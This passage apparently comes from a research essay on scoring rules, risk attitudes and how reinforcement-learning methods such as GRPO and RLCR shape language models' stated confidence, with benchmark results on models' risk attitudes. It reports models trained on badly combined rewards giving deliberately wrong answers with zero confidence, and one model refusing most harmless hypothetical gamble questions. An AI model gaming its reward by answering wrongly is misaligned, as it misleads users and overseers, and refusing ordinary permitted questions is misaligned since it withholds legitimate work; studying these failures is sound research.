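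Carvalho also showed how to use a tailored comonotonic rule to measure the weighting function. People report on events with known probabilities, and each report reveals one point of the function. Researchers can then use the function to turn later reports back into beliefs. This correction depends on having the right theory of choice. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues elicited probabilities in experiments and inferred significantly different beliefs depending on whether they assumed expected utility or rank-dependent utility.

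### A stake in the event

Kothiyal and colleagues deliberately add a bonus for one outcome, but forecasters often have such a stake already. An investor who forecasts a share price may own the shares, and an employee who forecasts a project's success may be promoted if it succeeds. A risk-neutral reporter ignores the stake because no report can change it. A risk-averse reporter uses the report as insurance, stating a lower probability to receive more if the event doesn't happen.

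Suppose the reporter gains an extra Δ if the event happens. Under exponential utility and the quadratic score, the formula for the best report becomes

logit r = logit p − θ(2r − 1 + Δ)

With θ = 1 and a belief of 0.8, the best report is 0.72 without a stake and 0.56 with a stake of 1, which equals the highest possible score. The same stake lowers the report for a belief of 0.5 from an honest 0.5 to 0.34. For a belief of 0.2, the stake reduces the error, because risk aversion alone raises the report to 0.28 and the stake lowers it to about 0.16. For a risk seeker, the stake raises the report instead. At θ = −1, the report for a belief of 0.8 rises from 0.90 to 0.965.

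Armantier and Treich proved that a larger stake lowers the report of any risk-averse reporter under any smooth, strictly proper rule. The report is honest only at the probability where the total payment is the same in both outcomes. Under the quadratic score, a stake of half the highest score moves that probability from one half to one quarter. If the stake is at least as large as the highest score, every report for an uncertain event is too low.

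They tested these predictions on two more groups in the same experiment. Participants received a bonus if the event happened, worth half the scoring rule's maximum payment in one group and twice that maximum in the other. For the simplest events, reports matched the true probabilities at about 0.48 without a bonus, 0.43 with the small one and 0.39 with the large one. The theory had predicted 0.25 for the small bonus and no such point for the large one. Participants lowered their reports mainly for likely events, and by less than the theory predicts. Perhaps they thought about the bonus and the scoring payment partly separately.

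### Betting on the event

The reporter may also be able to choose the stake, for example by buying shares or insurance. Suppose a bet wins k for each unit staked if the event happens and loses the stake otherwise. A risk-averse reporter who bets part of the available money has adjusted the bet until

p · k · u′(wealth if it happens) = (1 − p) · u′(wealth if it doesn't)

The condition for the best report has the same form, with (1 − r)/r in place of k. Both conditions can hold only if (1 − r)/r = k, which means r = 1/(1 + k), so the report does not depend on the reporter's belief. For a range of beliefs, the reporter states one half at even odds and one quarter at three to one. They use the bet to act on their belief and the scoring rule to move money between the outcomes, so others learn little from the forecast except the odds of the bet.

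Armantier and Treich gave two further groups 2,000 CFA francs, half the most the scoring rule could pay, to keep or bet on each event. A winning bet returned double the amount in one group and four times the amount in the other. Reports rose less steeply with the true probabilities than they did without a bet. For the simplest events, the slopes were 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.74 without a bet. Reports still varied, however, and in the group offered four times the amount they matched the true probabilities at about 0.40, not at the predicted 0.25. Participants who bet more on an event tended to misreport its probability more, as they would if they were using the scoring rule to insure their bets.

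In a laboratory, researchers can limit the problem by randomly choosing whether to pay for the forecast or the other decision. Participants never receive both payments, so they can't use one to hedge the other. Outside the laboratory, stakes are often much larger than any payment for a forecast, and only the reporter knows about them.

### When money matters more in one outcome

Even with no stake and no bet, a reporter may value a payment more if the event happens. Someone forecasting their own chance of serious illness might value money more when ill, because it would pay for care. Economists call this event-dependent utility, and it undermines the usual way of defining a belief through choices. In lecture notes on measuring beliefs, the economist Healy defines a person's belief in an event as p if they are indifferent between a sum paid if the event occurs and the same sum paid with probability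 p.

Suppose a person believes their chance of illness is 0.25 and values money twice as much when ill. A prize paid only if they fall ill is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to them. A prize paid with probability q, whatever their health, is worth q × (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1) = 1.25q. They are indifferent between the two prizes when q = 0.4, so the definition gives them a belief of 0.4. Someone who believes 0.4 and values money equally in both cases would make the same choices among all bets on the illness. The value of a bet depends only on the product of the probability and the value of money in each outcome, so bets alone can't separate the probability from the value of money.

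An unknown stake causes a similar problem. Armantier and Treich cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that observers who can't see a person's stakes can't recover unbiased beliefs from the rates at which the person trades money between outcomes. This holds even if the observers know the utility function and can run several experiments.

Robin Hanson's solution aims to elicit the probability that would result from updating a known, shared prior on the reporter's information. It targets this probability instead of the reporter's own belief because the person asking usually wants the information behind the belief. Before they receive their information, the participants play an insurance game. If they are Bayesians and play an equilibrium of the game, they afterward treat payments in lottery tickets as a risk-neutral person with the shared prior would. A proper scoring rule that pays in lottery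 tickets then elicits the updated probability.

In the illness example, suppose the shared prior is also 0.25, and a test gives a result that is six times as likely in people who will fall ill. The odds rise from 1:3 to 2:1, and the report after the insurance game is 0.67. Without the game, the doubled value of money would double those odds to 4:1, and the report would be 0.8. The method depends on people finding the equilibrium, and they must play the game before they receive the information. The game would therefore come too late for a language model that learned the relevant facts in training.

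### A model's stake in its own answer

A model that states confidence in its own answer has a stake in the outcome if it is also rewarded for being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues train models with such a reward, which is 1 − (1 − r)² for a right answer and −r² for a wrong one, where r is the stated confidence. Adding 1 to both rewards gives the comonotonic quadratic score of Kothiyal and colleagues, so the stake equals the full range of the score.

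If training maximizes the average reward, the stake does no harm. But if the spread of rewards also matters, the safe report moves from one half to 0, the only confidence at which the two payments are equal, so aversion to risk pulls every report downward. At θ = 1, a belief of 0.8 again produces a report of 0.56. Loss aversion with λ = 2.4 would turn a belief of 0.5 into a report of 0.29 and would produce no cluster of reports at 50%, so a model without such a cluster could still be loss averse.

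The stake can't simply be removed, because a model, unlike a weather forecaster, can affect the event it forecasts. Without the reward for being right, an honest report earns −p(1 − p) on average, so a model could get the highest score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding the reward raises the average to p², which is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right. Choosing at random whether to reward correctness or confidence, as in the laboratory remedy, would keep this incentive on average while removing the stake from any single reward. A model with a belief of 0.8 at θ = 1 would then report 0.72, the same as without a stake.

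Loss aversion and probability weighting are more speculative for models. An algorithm that averages rewards has no reference point below which losses count extra, and it weights each outcome by its actual frequency. A model that responds to a scoring rule in a prompt could still imitate these habits, because it learned from text written by people who have them. Carvalho and colleagues consider risk neutrality an acceptable assumption for computational agents because people can program them. That argument is weaker for language models, because developers train them rather than writing their utility functions by hand.

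## When training on a scoring rule is risk neutral and when it is not

Whether training on a score is risk neutral depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. The simplest algorithms are risk neutral. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method for training models to reason, is not risk neutral in its original form, and some newer algorithms are designed not to be.

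### Why ordinary policy gradients are risk neutral

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients. The model writes a response, and a program calculates its reward. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt, to get the response's advantage. It then changes the model's weights in proportion to the advantage, making the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

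This proportionality makes the algorithm risk neutral. Suppose an event happens in a share p of the questions that look alike to the model. A report of r then earns S(r, 1) in a share p of cases and S(r, 0) in the rest, so the average push toward that report is proportional to

p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0)

minus the baseline. This is the expected score, and under a strictly proper rule it is highest at r = p. A very bad score counts in proportion to its size and frequency, and the spread of the scores has no further effect.

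The model's own attitude to risk, if it has one, doesn't appear in the formula. A cautious model might start by reporting about 0.7 for events that happen 80% of the time. When it happens to report 0.75 instead, it scores higher on average, so training makes that report more likely.

The argument gives the direction of the average update, but it doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best report, because a model can't learn from reports it never tries. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a choice among 100 actions that have fixed rewards. When they started an ordinary policy gradient close to an action worth 0.6, it settled there without finding the action worth 1.

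Small changes to the reward can also make a proper rule improper. Developers often put a floor under the logarithmic score to avoid infinite penalties. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when they calculate this score, and they prove that the resulting rule is not proper. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.0005, reporting 0 scores the same as reporting 0.0005 when the outcome occurs and about 0.0005 points higher when it doesn't, so the rule slightly favors false certainty.

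### Training answers and confidence together

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It gives the model 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. The point for a right answer keeps the model from answering wrongly on purpose.

One extra point for a right answer is enough to ensure that the quadratic score rewards answers more likely to be right, but no fixed number of points is enough for the logarithmic score. If a right answer earns λ extra points, honestly reporting a probability p of being right earns λp + G(p) on average, where G is the convex function from Savage's construction. For this sum to rise with p, its slope, λ + G′(p), must be positive. G′(p) is the score for a right answer minus the score for a wrong one. Under the quadratic score, it is 2p − 1, which never falls below −1.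 Under the logarithmic score, it is the log-odds of p, which fall without limit as p approaches 0.

For example, suppose a right answer earns 1 point plus the logarithmic score, and the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. Giving that answer with honest confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would score higher by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues proved that this cannot happen with their quadratic reward, and they extended the result to other bounded proper scores.

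They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from some questions. They grouped answers by confidence and measured calibration error as the average gap between a group's confidence and its share of right answers. The error was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after training with RLCR, while accuracy was 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On mathematics, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

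These gains carried over only partly to other kinds of question. On six datasets that the first model hadn't trained on, its average calibration error was 0.21. That was much better than the untrained model's 0.40 and the 0.46 after training on correctness alone, but well above its 0.03 on familiar questions. A risk-neutral algorithm favors calibration on the questions it trains on, but that doesn't guarantee calibration on others.

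*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the RLCR reward from a different starting point. Each user wants an answer only if the model's confidence is at least t, and t differs from user to user. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. The model states a confidence r, which counts as answering at every threshold up to r and abstaining at every higher one. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally common, the average reward is 2r − r² for a right answer and −r² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a bounded version of the logarithmic score instead.

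A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics with the averaged reward had a smoothed calibration error of 0.032 on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 0.223 after training on correctness alone. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the error fell from 0.82 for the original model to 0.46, although the model answered only about 6% of the questions correctly.

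Wu and colleagues' more direct method failed. They stated a randomly chosen threshold t in each training prompt and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. How often the model refused hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. A model that always maximized expected reward would behave correctly under either method, so the failure arose because training did not reach the reward-maximizing behavior.

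### When a risk-neutral algorithm exploits the reward

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to answer wrongly when the reward favors it. They trained small models with different combinations of correctness and confidence rewards. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions grouped by difficulty, with some source paragraphs removed.

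| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus quadratic score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus twice the quadratic score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Quadratic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when the chance of success is below 50% with twice the quadratic score, or below about 65% with the logarithmic score. As the theory predicts, accuracy falls most, in relative terms, on hard questions, and it falls less with the doubled quadratic score than with the logarithmic one. Some models responded "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

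The damage varied widely between datasets. Doubling the quadratic score hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. When Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of the logarithmic score to about 0.19, cheating raised the expected reward only when the chance of success was below about 1.3%, and they found no sign of it. In all these cases the algorithm behaved as a risk-neutral maximizer should, so risk neutrality protects honesty only if the honest strategy also has the highest expected reward.

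Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that have the same best report but penalize deviations from it differently. One of them pays r for a right answer and r + log(1 − r) for a wrong one, where r is the reported confidence. If the true chance of being right is 0.5, a report of 0.7 loses 0.055 points on average compared with a report of 0.5, and a report of 0.3 loses 0.032. Under the quadratic score, either report loses 0.04. In most of their experiments, models were less overconfident when the reward penalized overconfidence more heavily.

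A perfectly trained model would give the same reports under all these rewards. Imperfect training makes the reports differ, and the differences can look like risk attitudes. For example, a model may understate its confidence because it was trained on a rule that penalized understatement less than overstatement.

### How GRPO's normalization rewards exaggeration

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt. In its original form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This standard-deviation normalization removes the proportionality that makes ordinary policy gradients risk neutral.

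For example, when there are two responses, their rewards are equally far from the average, so the division gives the better one an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference was. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that normalization then keeps only the sign of the difference.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8, and the two responses report 0.80 and 0.85. Their quadratic scores are 0.96 and 0.9775 if the event happens, and 0.36 and 0.2775 if it doesn't. The honest report has the higher expected score, 0.84 against 0.8375. But the exaggerated report scores higher 80% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 after normalization, compared with −0.00125 without it.

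The same calculation applies to any two reports. The higher one wins whenever the event happens, so if the event's probability is above one half, training pushes reports up to the highest number the model can state.

Larger groups don't solve the problem. In forecasting, all the responses in a group share the same outcome, because the event either happened or didn't. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that normalization then weights the two outcomes differently. The average push toward a report is approximately

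(p/σ₁)·[S(r, 1) − μ₁] + ((1 − p)/σ₀)·[S(r, 0) − μ₀]

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and typical standard deviation of the group's scores if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if it doesn't. Dividing by σ₁ and σ₀ is harmless only if they are equal.

When the reports in a group are close together, dividing scores by their spread within the group cancels the feature that makes a scoring rule proper. Near r = 0.8, raising the report by 0.05 gains about 0.02 quadratic points if the event happens and loses about 0.08 if it doesn't. If the event's probability is 0.8, the gain is a quarter of the size of the loss but happens four times as often, so the two balance. However, the spread of scores is also four times as large when the event doesn't happen, so normalization makes the gain and the loss the same size. Training then favors raising the report, because the gain is more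 frequent. The result is the improper rule that gives r points if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't.

This cancellation occurs under any smooth, strictly proper score. A small change in the report moves the two possible scores by amounts in the ratio (1 − r) to r, because both share the factor G″(r) from Savage's construction. The standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ are therefore in the same ratio, and the weights are in the ratio r to (1 − r). The effective target is the report that would maximize the expected score under these weights. Its odds are p/(1 − p) multiplied by r/(1 − r), which gives

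logit target = logit p + logit r

If p is 0.8 and the model reports 0.8, the target is 0.94. Once the model reports 0.94, the target rises to about 0.985, and after that to 0.996. For any p above one half, the target is always higher than the report, so the reports keep moving toward 1. For any p below one half, they keep moving toward 0. When p is exactly one half, the target equals the current report, whatever it is, so training doesn't move the report back to 0.5.

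The calculation leaves out ε, a small constant that programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A large ε would make the divisor nearly the same for both outcomes and so weaken the distortion. Ye and colleagues use 0.000001, which is far too small to do this unless the rewards in a group are almost identical.

### Evidence from forecasting experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO on a minimal model that only had to learn the frequency of an event in each of 20 categories. They drew the true frequencies at random between 0 and 1, let the model report any whole percentage from 1% to 99%, and rewarded it with the logarithmic score. With normalization, the model learned to report 99% for every category above one half and 1% for every category below, as the derivation predicts. Frequencies in the upper half of the range average 0.75, which is 0.24 below the reported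 0.99, and the model's measured calibration error was close to that difference, at 0.239.

They compared this result with those from three alternatives: GRPO without normalization, RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other responses as the baseline, and PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward. All three produced calibrated probabilities, with errors between 0.002 and 0.005.

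They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell, using results from real experiments. Each group contained four responses. The calibration error was 0.292 with normalization and between 0.036 and 0.040 with the alternatives. In both experiments, all four methods were about equally accurate when the researchers checked only whether each report was on the correct side of one half, so a developer who monitored accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

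Ye and colleagues extended the theory to events with more than two possible outcomes. They proved that, in large groups, normalization replaces each outcome's probability with

probability / (standard deviation of the scores if that outcome occurs + ε)

rescaled so that the results add up to 1. The effective target equals the true probabilities only if the standard deviations are all the same. It need not be more extreme than the truth. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scores vary twice as much when the first outcome occurs as when either of the others does. The target is then 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so normalization flattens the forecast and makes the wrong outcome look likeliest.

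In practice, normalization made forecasts too extreme. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search news articles and forecast events, and tested it on 230 events from a prediction market. They measured its forecasts with a Brier penalty from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The untrained model's penalty was 0.731. Training with the logarithmic score as the reward lowered the penalty to 0.687 without normalization but raised it to 0.779 with normalization.

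With the quadratic score as the reward, the penalty was 0.673 without normalization and 0.763 with it. Roughly half of this difference comes from invalid responses, which received the worst possible score. Out of 3,188 responses, 121 were invalid with normalization and 3 without. The comparison under the logarithmic score is less affected by invalid responses, because their numbers were similar (10 and 13). Under both rewards, normalization mainly hurt calibration, and the differences in how often the model picked the right outcome weren't statistically significant.

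Omitting the division is a simple remedy that several forecasting projects have adopted. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which compares rewards based on several families of proper scores, does this so that each rule keeps its original incentives.

### Why normalization is not a utility function

Normalized GRPO makes a model's reports too extreme because normalization acts like a set of weights on the outcomes. The model may look risk seeking, but these weights depend on how much the sampled reports differ, while a utility function depends on the level of each payment. For example, adding 1 point to every score if the event happens would change a risk-seeking reporter's best report, as a stake in the outcome does. It changes nothing under GRPO, because every response in the group receives the extra point and subtracting the group's average removes it.

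Multiplying the scores for one outcome by ten makes a proper rule improper, so a risk-neutral algorithm would produce different reports. Normalization divides out the factor of ten, so the updates stay the same apart from the effect of ε. If someone estimated a risk parameter from the reports of a model trained with normalization and used it to correct them, the correction would therefore rest on the wrong theory and could fail as soon as the rewards changed.

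This loss of scale may also have contributed to the failure of Wu and colleagues' experiment with thresholds, which used GRPO. If a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention, normalization produces the same two advantages whether the penalty for being wrong is 0.1 points or 99.

When a model chooses its own answers, as in RLCR, a group may contain both right and wrong ones. Most of the spread in rewards then comes from correctness, so normalizing by that spread distorts the reported confidence less. But when every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only because of the stated confidence, and normalization magnifies even tiny differences in favor of higher confidence. Groups in which every answer is wrong push confidence down in the same way, but they are much rarer. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, about 17% of groups of eight are entirely right, and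 only about three in a million are entirely wrong. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by training without normalization.

### When subtracting the group average matters

Subtracting the group's average reward is harmless in all these examples. Bereket and Leskovec show that, in a group of K responses, it multiplies the average update by (K − 1)/K without changing its direction. Their proof requires each response's reward to depend only on that response and the outcome.

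Gao and colleagues study rewards that also depend on the other responses in the group. In one of their examples, the model expresses probabilities by how often it gives each answer instead of stating a number. An answer's reward is twice its target probability minus the share of the other responses that give the same answer. The average reward is a quadratic score for the model's answer frequencies, so it is highest when they match the target probabilities.

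GRPO doesn't reach that target, even without normalization. A response that differs from the others raises their rewards as well as its own, which raises the group average that is subtracted from its reward. Gao and colleagues describe the result as a tournament among the responses. By their formula, if the target is 70% for one answer and 30% for another, training with groups of eight responses produces them about 97% and 3% of the time. With groups of two, the model always gives the more likely answer.

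The prediction was tested by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the distribution of human answers to opinion surveys. With two responses per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. An alternative that credits each response with its effect on the whole group lowered the error to 0.08. A stated probability avoids the tournament between responses, because its score doesn't depend on the other responses.

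### Training that is risk sensitive by design

Some researchers change the objective on purpose. Jiang and colleagues wanted models to explore more ways of solving a problem, so they made the algorithm risk seeking. For each prompt, their objective is

(1/β) · log E[e^(β·reward)]

where E is the average over the model's responses to that prompt. They then average the result over prompts. This is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility with θ = −β, so a positive β is risk seeking. As β grows, the objective moves from the average reward toward the best reward among the responses. On mathematics problems, the method raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed, and it maintained or improved the success rate of single attempts.

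Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, did the opposite by training models to avoid rare but very toxic responses, which good responses can offset in an ordinary average. Their algorithm starts with whole batches of responses and gradually narrows to those with the lowest rewards, so that it maximizes the average reward of the worst responses. In tests with two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, it improved responses most for the most toxic or negative prompts.

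Normalized GRPO also has a curved objective when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) credits Davis and Recht with showing that, in very large groups, it maximizes the average over questions of 2·arcsin(√q), where q is the model's success rate on a question. A related method, MaxRL, maximizes the average of log q. Both functions rise with q, so a higher success rate on any question is still an improvement, and the curve changes only how much weight each question gets. Under normalized GRPO, a question with a 95% success rate gets 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50% rate. This helps explain why the same division can be useful for training on correctness but harmful for training on probabilities.

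None of these objectives was designed for stated confidence, but we can calculate their effect on it. The table gives the best single report under the quadratic score when the true probability is 0.8. In the first column of results, the outcome varies between responses to the same question, for example when some of a model's answers are right and others are wrong. In the second, all responses share one outcome, as in forecasting.

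| What training maximizes | Outcome varies between responses | All responses share one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Jiang and colleagues' objective, β = 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Logarithm of each question's average score | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Average of e^score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average of the worst half of all scores | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Whether training is risk neutral depends on whether it averages over the possible outcomes before or after it applies the curved function. Jiang and colleagues' objective applies an exponential, takes the average for one question and then applies a logarithm. If the outcome varies between responses to that question, the objective averages over outcomes between the exponential and the logarithm, and the model gains by exaggerating. In forecasting, every response that gives the same report gets the same score, so the logarithm undoes the exponential,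 and training then takes an ordinary average over questions.

The opposite is true of taking the logarithm of each question's average score. If outcomes vary between responses, training averages over them before taking the logarithm, so the logarithm can't change which report is best. In forecasting, training takes the logarithm of each score before averaging over outcomes, so the logarithm acts like the utility function of a risk-averse reporter. Applying a nonlinear function to every individual reward, as in the fourth row, distorts reports in both settings.

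Strong risk seeking can make randomizing between reports better than giving any single one, even where Jiang and colleagues' objective leaves the best single report unchanged. Under the quadratic score, this happens only if β is above 2. At β = 3, a model predicting an event with a 50% chance would do best by reporting about 0.07 half the time and about 0.93 the other half, because the objective gives most weight to whichever report turns out better.

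Worst-case averages distort reports in both settings because they select which responses to count after the outcomes are known. Suppose a large batch contains only questions with a probability of 0.8, and training maximizes the average of the worst half of the scores. If the model reports more than one half, its worst scores come from the 20% of cases in which the event didn't happen. These cases make up 40% of the worst half, so training favors a report of 0.6. If the probability is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, the best report is exactly one half. Loss aversion produces the same kind of bunching in people.

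## What risk attitudes language models show

A language model can be risk-averse or risk-seeking even if its training algorithm is risk-neutral. Models learn from text written by people, who mostly dislike risk, and later training can make the models more or less cautious. Their risk attitudes matter when someone states a scoring rule in a prompt or promises a model real resources. Researchers have studied these attitudes mainly by offering models hypothetical gambles. Many of the newest models choose the option with the highest expected value, but several become more cautious when the amounts are large or when they choose on behalf of a person.

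### Choosing between a sure amount and a gamble

Researchers usually offer a model a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, then vary the sure amount to find where the model switches. The sure amount at that point is the model's certainty equivalent. Suppose the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal chances, so its expected value is 10. A model that takes a sure 8 tokens over the gamble is risk averse, and one that turns down a sure 12 is risk seeking. The risk premium is how much expected value the model will give up for certainty, usually stated as a percentage.

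*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization Rethink Priorities, used this method to test nine models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Some gambles were for dollars, and others were for tokens with no stated use, so that the models couldn't simply repeat what people say about money.

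In the token version, a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, rather than 10, counts as risk neutral. The sure amounts rise in steps of one, so if a model prefers the gamble to a sure 9 but accepts a sure 10, its switching point is taken as 9.5. A risk-neutral model can accept the sure 10 because that is the gamble's expected value.

Because all the gambles had even odds, the results can't show whether a model that accepts less than the expected value has a concave utility function, gives the better outcome too little weight, or is loss averse. These explanations imply different reports under a scoring rule.

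### Newer models are closer to risk neutrality

Mikaelson and colleagues tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations to see how risk attitudes had changed over time. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The trend was less regular among smaller models. The mini version of GPT-4.1 was slightly risk seeking, at 10.02, and the nano version of GPT-5.4 was very cautious, at 7.06. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

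Newer models, except Claude Opus 5, also gave steadier answers when the researchers reworded the question or changed its format. When the researchers repeated the same questions, Opus 5's certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with 0.03 or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Its certainty equivalent changed by 1.46 tokens when they listed all the sure amounts together instead of asking about them one at a time, and by 0.95 when they changed the order of the two options. Neither change affected the other three models. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but it was the least stable by these measurements.

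Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. It refused every question about gambling with its own tokens and 69% of those about tokens for a person. A refusal isn't a choice of the sure amount and gives no certainty equivalent, though the researchers describe the refusals as extreme risk aversion. The wording of the prompt seems to have caused many of them. In a scenario about its own autonomy, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first in the prompt and 1% of the time when the sure option did.

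### Larger amounts make several models more cautious

The dollar gambles paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within about 4% of risk neutrality at every amount. The other four models in this test became more cautious as the amounts grew.

A risk premium can be converted into a predicted report under a scoring rule. With exponential utility, the premium on this gamble, as a share of its expected value, is

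(1/θ) · log[(e^(θ/2) + e^(−θ/2))/2]

where θ is the risk parameter when the expected value counts as one unit. A premium of 5% gives θ = 0.40, and a premium of 15% gives θ = 1.28. If a quadratic score pays at most the gamble's expected value, the same θ goes into the earlier formula, logit r = logit p − θ(2r − 1). The last two columns of the table show the resulting reports for a belief of 0.8.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Predicted report at $10 | Predicted report at $10 million |
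|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.73 | 0.66 |

These predictions are only illustrations, which assume that a model treats a scoring rule like any other gamble and that its caution comes from a curved utility function. Loss aversion could produce the same premiums but different reports. In Offerman and Palley's simple model, a 15% premium implies that losses count 1.86 times as much as gains. Every belief from 0.35 to 0.65 would then lead to a report of exactly 0.5, whereas under exponential utility a belief of 0.6 leads to a report of 0.56.

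The premiums also suggest that smaller payments would do little to make these models' reports more honest. For Opus 5, the measured premiums imply that cutting the payments from $10 million to $10 lowers θ only from 1.28 to 0.40, which moves the predicted report from 0.70 to 0.76. If the model had constant absolute risk aversion, the same cut would divide θ by a million and practically remove the distortion.

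Mikaelson and colleagues suggest two reasons why caution grows with the amount. The models may have picked up the pattern from people, who showed it in experiments with real money. Or safety training may teach models to be more careful when a decision has larger consequences.

### Who receives the payoff and what it buys

The researchers also varied who would receive the tokens. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B chose in much the same way for themselves, a person or another AI system. The table gives the certainty equivalents of the other five models. A value of about 9.5 is risk-neutral.

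| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

All five models were most cautious when choosing for a person. They may have been predicting what the person would want, since most people are risk averse. If so, the choices reflect the model's predictions about its user's preferences, and a model could behave differently under a scoring rule that offers it points than under one that offers the user money.

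Next, the researchers attached consequences to the tokens. More tokens meant more computing power for an AI system, or stronger steering of its later responses toward helpfulness. For a person, each token was worth $10. Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain tokens, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them toward the sure amount. Different models responded to different consequences. Opus 5 became more cautious when the tokens affected itself or another AI, while Gemini 3.8 Flash responded only to money for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of the consequences.

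In realistic scenarios, an apparent risk attitude can reflect how much the model values what is offered. One scenario let the model choose between making 14 out of every 100 of its decisions without human review and taking an even chance of 80 or 10. The gamble's expected value is 45, so choosing the 14 looks extremely risk averse. But when Opus 5 chose the 14, it explained that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its mistakes. A model that doesn't want more independence has no reason to gamble for it, whatever its attitude to risk.

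Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the 13 scenarios. Most other models were close to risk neutral in nearly all of them. The main exception was a choice between two funds for teachers' pensions, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk averse.

### Reasoning and conversational models

Part of the shift toward neutrality may come from training models to reason. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and with an imaginary agent that always maximizes expected payoff. They varied the order of the options, described the same payoffs as gains or losses, and sometimes asked for an explanation. They calculated how closely the choices correlated across all these conditions.

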